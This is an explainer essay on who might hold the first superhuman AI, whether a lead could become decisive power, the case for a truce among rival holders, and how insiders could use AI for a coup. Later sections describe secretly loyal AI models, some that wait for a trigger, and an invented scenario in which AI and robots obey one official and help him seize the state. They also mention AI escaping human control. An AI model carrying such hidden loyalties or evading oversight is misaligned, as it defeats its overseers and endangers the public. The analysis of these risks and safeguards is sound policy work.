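# Power among the first holders of superhuman AI, and the case for an agreement between them

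## Who would hold the first superhuman AI, and what would a truce among them be?

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of mental work, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Older writing calls it transhuman intelligence. Nobody has built such a system, but several companies are trying to. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Some researchers and officials believe that whoever builds superhuman AI first could gain lasting power over everyone else. That belief gives rivals a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for safety. This is the reason for proposing that the strongest companies and states agree, before anyone has won, that none of them will try to take sole control.

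In news reports from late 2026, "super intelligence", or SI, can mean any AI, because the Trump administration uses the term where most people say AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), for example, uses SI in its headline for AI of any kind in military decisions, and later reports a warning about machines that would outthink everyone.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's singleton

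The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic reason for thinking that the first such machine would matter so much. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase people now use for any burst of very fast AI progress that results from AI systems improving AI.

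Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Some later quotations leave out this condition. Good also thought that someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario that shows how the loop might start. By 2029, a company called Apex AI has an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists do. Its systems improve very quickly, and its competitors begin intelligence explosions of their own within months. Real companies already use AI in their research, enough that *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual survey of the field, puts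 "AI is building AI" at its head. But Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast the loop would run. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case the loop would run slowly or stall.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named one possible outcome of all this, a singleton, which he defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and would control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced. A singleton could therefore be pleasant to live under, but Bostrom worried about a bad one. When a state ruins itself today, its people can leave, its neighbours can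 overtake or invade it, and its reformers can copy better-run countries. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours.

A singleton is a condition of the world that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to bring about. Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Counter considerations on AI arms races* gives his definition, under which an actor's technological and other advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This means its lead is large enough to dominate all rivals combined.

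The standard example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to establish a singleton, and people still argue about whether it could have. In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader thought that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The same readers disagreed about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but also with the help of disease and many local allies.

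### The likely holders at the end of 2026

An AI holder is a company, a government, or a group within either, that decides how to use a leading AI system. At the end of 2026, the leading companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

The first two, Anthropic and OpenAI, are very close. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a scoreboard from late November, gave both the same model score of 174. Anthropic had annualised revenue of $81 billion and OpenAI about $70 billion, and they were worth about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion respectively. Anthropic has committed to buying $895 billion of compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the calculations they perform), and OpenAI $750 billion. Zvi put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and three points behind on another.

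Parekh calls this a two-horse race. Pejic (2026) uses the same phrase in a December opinion piece, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, but he describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", meaning it could raise new money only at a lower valuation. The two commentators do not seem to mean the same two companies. The ranking of the leading companies is evidently not settled, and a list of likely holders from this winter could be out of date by the summer.

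China's contenders include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The Arabic news site Elbadil, in *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), placed DeepSeek beside the three American leaders in a comparison of top models because of its price, rating DeepSeek V4.1-Flash the best value among open-weight models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run it, and the maker gives up most of its control over how people use it. If the first superhuman AI were open-weight, it would have no single holder.

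Each group of companies answers to a government that can direct it. President Trump said in November that the United States was first, China second and nobody else close, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). The list of companies fits that ranking, though a president has reasons to make such a claim regardless. Washington can direct its own developers in several ways, and in August it was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. It also has some control over Chinese developers, because it decides which American-designed chips they may buy. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip China could buy under licence in November was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including for Chinese firms that rent computing power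 abroad. Beijing controls Chinese companies at least as firmly as Washington controls American ones.

Whichever country or company has the first superhuman AI, control could rest with the state, the company, or a few people inside either. AI makes control by a few people more plausible than it used to be. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone who runs an undertaking of that size has to persuade the staff that its purpose is at least acceptable, but an AI workforce would remove much of that need. Grace remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, a small group inside the project would have found that hard. A small group with millions of AI workers might not find it hard to dominate the world.

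The official holder and the real one could also come apart. In the Apex scenario the American government puts all AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour Apex in whatever they recommend. Such a system has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. On paper the state holds the AI; in practice a few executives do. (How insiders might go further and seize power outright is a separate matter.)

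### The argument for a truce

The argument for a truce is that early control of superhuman AI could bring decisive power, and if it does, rivals who each fear losing might all do better by giving up the bid for sole control.

People who reject a truce often still accept the first step in the case for one, that a lead in AI can grow into dominance. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and concludes that the free world has to get it before China does. Others doubt the first step. An intelligence explosion might never come, or might fizzle and let the laggards catch up, and commercial competition might keep strong AI in many hands. 80,000 Hours, which is worried about concentrated power, grants all of these possibilities. If the doubters are right, there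 is much less to make a truce about, so the case for one depends on this first step.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses the early nuclear age to show what rivals in superhuman AI could face. If Russia learns that America will have the bomb next year, it can surrender or try some desperate move to destroy the programme. If America has the bomb and knows that Russia will have it next year, it can strike now or let the advantage go and live through the Cold War. The side that is behind may turn to sabotage out of fear, while the leader is tempted to use its advantage before losing it. Before either point, AI holders would race, giving up safety or caution to be first.

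No one in such a race can be sure of winning it. A company or state that gives itself an even chance of gaining everything also has to accept an even chance of ending up at a rival's mercy. The people who run it are mostly rich and powerful already, so they have a lot to lose and not much more that they need. This is why 80,000 Hours thinks that preventing extreme concentration is in the interest of most powerful people today. It is also easier to agree on fair shares before anyone knows who will win. Bostrom wrote that a state, group or individual that wins a decisive technological lead may keep enormous resources for itself, whereas a world order that the parties had created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

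The second step is weaker where one side expects to win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and a government that believes this will see a truce mainly as giving up its lead. Each party would also need a way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement and to deter them from defecting, that is, breaking it openly or in secret to gain an advantage. Even honest parties can face what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. This problem is serious with a technology that might make its owner much stronger within months.

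### Kinds of truce

A truce, in the broad sense, is any formal or informal arrangement in which AI holders limit their bids for sole control on condition that the others do the same. The main kinds differ in what the parties must give up.

| Arrangement | What the parties do | What they sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Informal truce | Each holder slows its most dangerous work for as long as it sees the others doing so. | The chance to pull ahead while rivals wait, with no remedy if one of them cheats. |
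| Treaty that limits development | States bind themselves and their companies to a ceiling, for example on the compute that goes into one system. | The benefits of stronger AI while the ceiling holds, and some secrecy, since others must be able to check. |
| Council | The parties keep their own projects but submit the largest decisions to a joint body. | The final say over their own AI, which for a state means some of its sovereignty. |
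| Joint project | The parties pool staff and compute and build the first superhuman AI together. | Their separate projects and trade secrets and, for whoever is in front, the lead itself. |
| Pledge to share benefits | Each holder promises the others a share of the gains if it wins. | Part of the winnings, and for the losers any real say over the winner. |

By late 2026 only faint versions of such a truce existed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the leading companies in August as if they were driving under a yellow flag, which in motor racing tells drivers to slow down and not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. They also had no equivalent of the race officials who show the flag and punish anyone who ignores it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models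 by 19 November. Zvi, in *AI #197*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a second essay on pacing the frontier, listing steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Such restraint might invite a truce, but it becomes one only when each side's restraint depends on the other's.

The two governments had a little more on record. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI. The agreement restricts one use of the technology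 and leaves both sides free to try to win that competition.

Offers to share benefits need scrutiny for a similar reason. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies should spread the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". The offer may be generous, but the coalition making it expects to be ahead and is asking the others to accept its lead. A pledge among rivals, by contrast, would have to bind whichever of them won.

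The more binding forms of truce could concentrate too much power. A council that could overrule every government on AI, and enforce its rulings, would be close to a singleton, and Bostrom's warning about a bad singleton would apply to it even if the negotiations had been fair. People who want power spread widely have reason to be wary of a strong truce as well as of a sole winner.

### Misuse and escape

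Superhuman AI poses two dangers that are easily confused. In the first, the AI does what its holder wants, and the holder uses it to rule everyone else. In the second, the AI escapes human control and pursues aims that nobody chose. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had the second in mind when he wrote in November that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field.

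Research that makes AI reliably obedient helps to prevent escape, but it can also increase the danger of dictatorship, because an aspiring dictator would want a perfectly obedient AI. Good's condition that the machine be docile does not specify whom it should obey.

Supporters of a truce hope it would reduce the risk of takeover both by people and by AI. If no party can take sole control, none can use the AI to rule the rest. Without the fear that a rival will get there first, each party can also take the time to test its systems properly and stop when the tests go badly. Some protections would guard against both risks because, as 80,000 Hours argues, some of the dynamics that could let an AI seize power could also let the people who control it do so.

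The different kinds of truce would not serve the two purposes equally well. A pledge to share benefits makes defeat less frightening, but it does only a little to prevent escape because the parties still race. A treaty that slows everyone down gives more time for safety work but postpones the question of who will hold power afterwards. A joint project ends the race among its members but gathers the most capable AI in one place, where a few insiders might take it over. Any truce among the holders primarily protects them from one another, so the billions of people outside it would need separate protection. Some people would even accept more concentrated power for the sake of safety, and 80,000 Hours lists the idea that it could reduce other risks from AI among the main arguments against its own position.

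## Could a lead in AI become control over every rival?

The case for a truce starts with the claim that a lead in AI can grow into dominance, which depends on a series of steps. A company or state that is some months ahead puts its AI to work on AI research, which widens its lead. It turns the wider lead into money, hacking ability and weapons, then uses these to stop its rivals from ever catching up. If any step failed, the leader might end up rich and feared but would still be one power among several.

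"World domination" is too vague to test. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of blog posts, proposes a more practical standard. The leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. It must also be plausibly willing to do so. A terrorist group might be willing to release a plague that killed nearly everyone, but a democracy would not, so being able to release one would give a democracy no advantage.

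### The head start and the speed of take-off

Bostrom compares the leader's head start over its nearest rival with the length of the take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the take-off lasts a week and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader has superhuman AI before the rival's take-off begins. If the take-off lasts ten years, the two projects' take-offs overlap almost entirely, and several other projects are probably taking off at the same time.

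According to Grace, who summarised the chapter, Bostrom found that leading projects in the past were usually a few months to a few years ahead. A take-off of days or weeks would therefore tend to produce one winner, unlike a take-off of decades. The outcome is harder to predict for take-offs of intermediate length. Bostrom points out that even if two projects' take-offs overlap, the one that starts just behind can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence if progress keeps accelerating.

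Suppose a rival is four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the same four months contain almost nine doublings, and the leader is about 400 times as capable. But the rival is still only four months behind, and will reach the leader's present level in that time unless somebody stops it. The leader would have to use its advantage within those months or find a way to make the gap last. It is also unclear what "400 times as capable" would mean in a war.

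*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that if AI keeps developing along its present lines, take-off will be slow, lasting months to years, because large language models take a long time to train. Several projects would then probably be taking off at once, which makes a single winner less likely.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could gain such an advantage even in a slow take-off. For the sake of argument, he accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a project could do this at 30% or more.

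He starts with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks one ship of a new type could often have beaten a whole fleet of old ones. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, three years should be enough in a world that changes ten times as fast, and less than four months in one that changes a hundred times as fast.

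No country got thirty years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo also has to explain how an AI project could pull so far ahead. He argues that it could hoard its discoveries. If several projects can each publish their discoveries or keep them secret, they can all use whatever is published, but each has only its own secrets. The project with the most secrets leads, and it can widen its lead by keeping them and producing new ones a little faster than the runner-up, even if the rest of the world combined invents more. If the secrets also speed up its research, the gap grows faster still.

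England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo gives a good reason not to treat a slow take-off as a guarantee against a single winner, but his 30% is hard to defend. In his scenario, leaks and spying cut the leader's one-year lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they equal only 5 to 50 years. The world would have to change at least 60 times as fast for six months to match the thirty years he started from. His historical comparisons are also guesses ("I'm no historian," he writes), and many of them predate nuclear weapons.

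### What automated research has done so far

All of this assumes that AI can greatly speed up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of this effect in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked whether better AI alone would keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

Their answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

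- how much extra research effort improves algorithms
- how much more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms add to the capability of AI

If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up on its own, and if it is below 1, progress slows down unless people add more researchers or compute. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They set the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research group Epoch AI scores models. For progress to keep speeding up on its own, the second must then be at least about 0.15, meaning each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

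The real gain seems to be lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even four times is very likely an overestimate.

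So the loop was probably not sustaining itself when they wrote in September. They call the calculation rough and think the 9% is rising. Some inputs are old, including a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, and almost no public figures show how the companies divide their research budgets. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.8.

The laboratories' own figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collected, all point upwards:

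- Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.
- The code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute that went to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

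These figures don't measure how fast AI itself improves. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and a hundredfold increase is less impressive if the share started out tiny.

There is little sign yet that automated research has given any company a clear lead. Anthropic and OpenAI were still level on Parekh's scoreboard in late November. This is only weak evidence against a widening lead, because two companies with equally good AI would speed up together.

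A strong feedback loop might not favour any single project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which organisations that share their improvements can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying, even when none of them could do this alone. The resulting intelligence explosion would not clearly belong to any one organisation. If every leading company hoarded its discoveries, as Kokotajlo expects, the shared loop might weaken. In the same model, self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, so a steady pace today is not much reassurance.

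Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad abilities. AI may become extremely good at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making software more efficient, without becoming nearly as good at running a factory or planning a campaign. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. A laboratory could then be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in anything it could use against a rival.

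### From a technical lead to an economic one

Small differences in growth add up if they last. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 150% a year while the other grows by 100%. The first multiplies by 2.5 every year and the second by 2. After ten years, the slower economy is about a thousand times its original size, but the faster one is about nine times as large as the slower one. These rates are invented and far above anything a large economy has achieved, though some people expect AI and robots to make very high rates possible.

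In this example the growth rates simply stay different. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when that would happen. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself and the income gap widens until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The definition concerns the leader's capacity to dominate, whether or not it intends to.

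Sytsma's model has two blocs with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human labour completely. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. The follower tends to close these gaps by imitating the leader and investing. The lead lasts if feedback widens the gaps faster than the follower closes them, which can happen in three ways.

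| Route | What feeds on itself | Simulated runs that reached a hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up the leader's work on still better AI. | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat | Income from AI pays for more hardware, which allows more use, better AI and more income. | 80 |
| Development flywheel | Widespread use produces experience and data that improve the AI, which leads to wider use. | 2 |

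Each route has a mathematical condition. The flywheel has two feedback rates, the rate at which use improves the AI and the rate at which better AI increases use. The lead compounds if their product is larger than the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and use close by themselves. In one of Sytsma's example scenarios, the feedback rates are 0.05 and 0.1, and both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year. Since 0.005 is smaller than 0.0625, the follower catches up. In another, both feedback rates are 0.9 and both gaps close at 0.2. Since 0.81 is larger than 0.04, the leader pulls away, even though its AI never improves itself.

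Self-reinforcing growth from AI rarely lasts, because a bloc that uses more and more AI soon runs short of hardware. An advantage in hardware then matters more. The shortage protects the leader's position if it can spend its extra income on new chips and data centres faster than the follower can.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower could recover and the gap tended to close. The income gap reached a hundredfold within twenty years in 39% of the runs with a three-month head start and slow-moving investment, and in 62% of those with a two-year head start and fast-moving investment. The length of the head start mostly affected how large the lead became and had little effect on whether it would compound.

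Sytsma drew each parameter at random from a wide range, so these percentages reflect the ranges chosen and aren't probabilities of real outcomes. The parameter that determines whether better AI speeds up the leader's progress ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero amounts to an intelligence explosion. About five runs in eight therefore had an explosion built in. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, only 82, or roughly one in eighteen, produced a hundredfold gap. The model supports the view that an intelligence explosion would probably make a lead last, but it gives much less support to the idea that ordinary economic feedback would do so, though it shows that this is possible.

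The routes also differ in how much time they leave for a response. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although some explosions produced the gap in only three years. He then let the follower slow the leader's research and restrict its ability to expand once the leader was five times as rich. This prevented the hundredfold gap in more than 90% of the cases without an explosion but in only 12% of those with one. Earlier action worked better than later action, even when it was weaker.

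Income is not the same as control, and the model leaves out armies, alliances and third countries. It also assumes that the AI works reliably and obeys its owners.

### From wealth to force

Aschenbrenner describes the military step in *Situational Awareness*, the series that includes his essay on the free world. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night and compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. In his scenario, the leader gets hacking tools that can cripple much of an enemy's forces, then swarms of drones, then weapons nobody has thought of yet. Robot factories produce all of this in enormous quantities.

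Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

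The example supports his point about winning battles, but not about control. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein then ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Removing him took an invasion, and the occupation that followed went badly. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. To control every rival, whoever led in AI would have to beat much stronger countries and then keep them from rebuilding, perhaps forever.

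A private company would have a further problem, because it has no army. Christiano thought that a company with economically dominant AI would be much more likely to see its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing the world's resources. The last steps are therefore easier to imagine for a state, or for a company that works with one, than for a company on its own. (A small group that took over a state from inside would avoid this problem.)

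Cyber attacks are the exception, since software weapons don't need factories. But they depend more on secrecy, because a rival that learns of a weakness in its networks can repair it. A state can frighten others by displaying its missiles, but it gains nothing from a secret weapon without using it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls such weapons covert capabilities and notes that they tend to do more harm for this reason.

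### Why a lead might not be enough

In 2014 Christiano raised the difficulty that one project is tiny compared with the rest of the world. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. New technologies usually spread before their owners gain that large an advantage, because the owners earn more by selling them.

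The companies have grown a lot since then. Christiano's figures imply a target of about $10 trillion. Taking Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion a year as a rough estimate of its budget, the company would need to become about 120 times as productive, rather than 10,000 times. That is still a huge jump, and its rivals would be improving too, but it is much less far-fetched. Kokotajlo's hoarding argument also applies here, since a project can keep its lead over each rival without inventing more than all of them combined. One of Grace's readers added that a project might not need to outweigh the whole economy if it could overcome the world's main armies.

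The most likely way to lose a lead is for others to copy the technology. Britain lost its lead in machinery and America lost its dominance in semiconductors, and in January 2025 DeepSeek appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. AI may be especially easy to steal. A trained model is a file, and Aschenbrenner believes someone could explain the most important algorithms in an hour-long call. In 2024 he thought American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their secrets.

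Kokotajlo replies that spies and careless employees won't work 100 times faster just because research does. If a theft takes a year to arrange and the field moves on every month, the thief gets something out of date. This is a fair point about individual ideas, but it is less convincing if the thief takes an AI that can itself do research, because the thief can then start its own intelligence explosion if it has enough compute. Even Sytsma's estimate for a strong intelligence explosion assumes that the leader loses three-quarters of its extra speed to imitation and the spread of ideas. That fraction is a guess, and the model's results depend heavily on it.

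Physical work could slow the leader down too. Even a brilliant weapon design needs materials, power and tests, and an army has to learn to use the weapon. AI research faces a similar problem, because new algorithms need compute for experiments, and some only bring gains in very large training runs. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Aschenbrenner accepts that frictions like these could slow things down, but he argues that the leader only needs weapons a few decades better than everyone else's, not godlike technology, and that robots could eventually build the factories. But if the leader needs two years to build its new weapons and is only six months ahead, its rivals may have superhuman AI before the first weapon is ready.

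Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle. It works because a country that suffers a devastating attack can still strike back. To defeat it, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's weapons, remove the leaders who can order their use, or protect its own people from the response. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this with better sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that is still launched.

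Perhaps they could, but a plan like this has to work almost perfectly the first time, and the attacker can't rehearse it against the real enemy. One missed submarine could destroy several cities. The attacker also needs the political will to strike. In the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union had little ability to retaliate against the United States, some senior American officers wanted a preventive war. Eisenhower refused because so many people would probably die: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

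Nuclear weapons wouldn't protect a country from everything. They deter an attack, but they can't stop a rival's economy from growing to nine or a hundred times the size of one's own. A leader might gain a great deal of control by trade, bribery and pressure without ever giving anyone a reason to launch. This would be slower than conquest, and it would leave a nuclear-armed rival able to refuse the demands it cared about most. (The rival might also sabotage the leader's project long before this point.)

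### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to win the race partly because he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Robot soldiers and police would never mutiny, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, but he favours free societies because they can notice and correct their mistakes.

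He also thinks China could compete. In 2024 he judged its best models comparable only to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected that China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. So he wants the United States to secure its laboratories immediately and build its largest data centres at home.

Safety is part of his argument for a large lead. With a two-year lead, the democracies could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure their AI was under control, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. He dismisses a treaty between equals as fanciful, because if a few months' lead would be decisive, either side could win by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return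 for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider the race itself a serious danger to American security. They would rather make the country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

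Aschenbrenner's plan works best if the United States is well ahead and can stay there. A government can't just choose to have a two-year lead. He thought the American lead would vanish unless security improved quickly. If the lead shrinks to a few months, his reasoning implies that both sides will rush through the most dangerous period with no time for caution. Even if the plan succeeds, the deal he describes faces the commitment problem, because China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country strong enough to break it.

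## How could a few people inside a leading project seize power?

A company that leads in AI has no army, so it would find it hard to turn its lead into rule over anyone. But a few people inside the company, or inside the government above it, could take over a state that already has an army. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report published by the Oxford research group Forethought, that AI could let a small group or even one person do this, including in an established democracy.

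### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to arrest protesters, collect taxes and run the power stations, and any of them might refuse. Davidson gave an example from Ghana in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast. Officers took power in a coup, but so many parts of society were unhappy with how the country was run that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

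Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded, some with only a few battalions. Davidson explains this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight others from their own country, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters take a radio station and some important buildings, then announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army goes along. Coups like this almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

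Robots that could do a soldier's job would obey whoever their developers had trained them to obey. A leader who used them would not have to win soldiers over or worry that they might change their minds. AI could also do the work of officials who might resign and workers who might strike, and the leader could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in the coup. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that countries now need healthy and empowered citizens to stay competitive, and that AI seems likely to reverse this. A government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies would also depend less on its voters, much as some governments with large oil revenues do.

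All of this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2026, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, though the whole army would not need to be automated. Davidson thinks 10% of the forces might be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% were AI systems that did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, which puts the orders of one person or a small group above everything else. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits because those would slow the work. The engineers would then help with dangerous but lawful requests, which might include tampering with the next model. An army in a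 hurry might likewise train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Better rules are hard to write because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal.

A singular loyalty can be open, but a secret loyalty, like that of Apex's AI advisers, is hidden. Secret loyalties vary in breadth, according to a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. In the narrowest form, the model waits for a fixed trigger and then takes one planned action. In the broadest form, it judges for itself when to act and what would help.

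In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical work. Once AI does the research, a chief executive could order it to do this work without anyone else knowing. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty to its successor, until the armed forces were using a model that had it.

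The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading projects, and fewer people inside each project could have access. A company might keep a model that is superhuman at hacking or weapons design away from most of its staff, while its chief executive demanded unmonitored use, citing productivity. A head of state could demand the same, citing national security. Anyone with such access could plant hidden loyalties in AI systems that people with weaker AI could not detect.

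### The Reeves scenario

Forethought uses an invented scenario about an official called Nathan Reeves to show how the risk factors might combine. Most of the safeguards below come from the same report.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into Project Prometheus and gives Reeves very broad authority. | Keep several projects, or divide authority over the single one and let Congress and the courts oversee it. |
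| Automation | Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | Keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development. |
| Sabotage | He fears that the Pentagon will weaponise his technology. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders his AI workforce to do it. | Train AI to refuse such orders, log all requests, and make large training runs depend on several people's approval. |
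| Testing | Outside security tests find nothing, because nobody else has AI as good. | Give auditors the training data, the code and AI of similar ability. |
| Deployment | The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. | Buy from independent suppliers, and fit off-switches that work without the AI's cooperation. |
| Coup | The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. | Use the off-switches, or send forces that Reeves doesn't control. |

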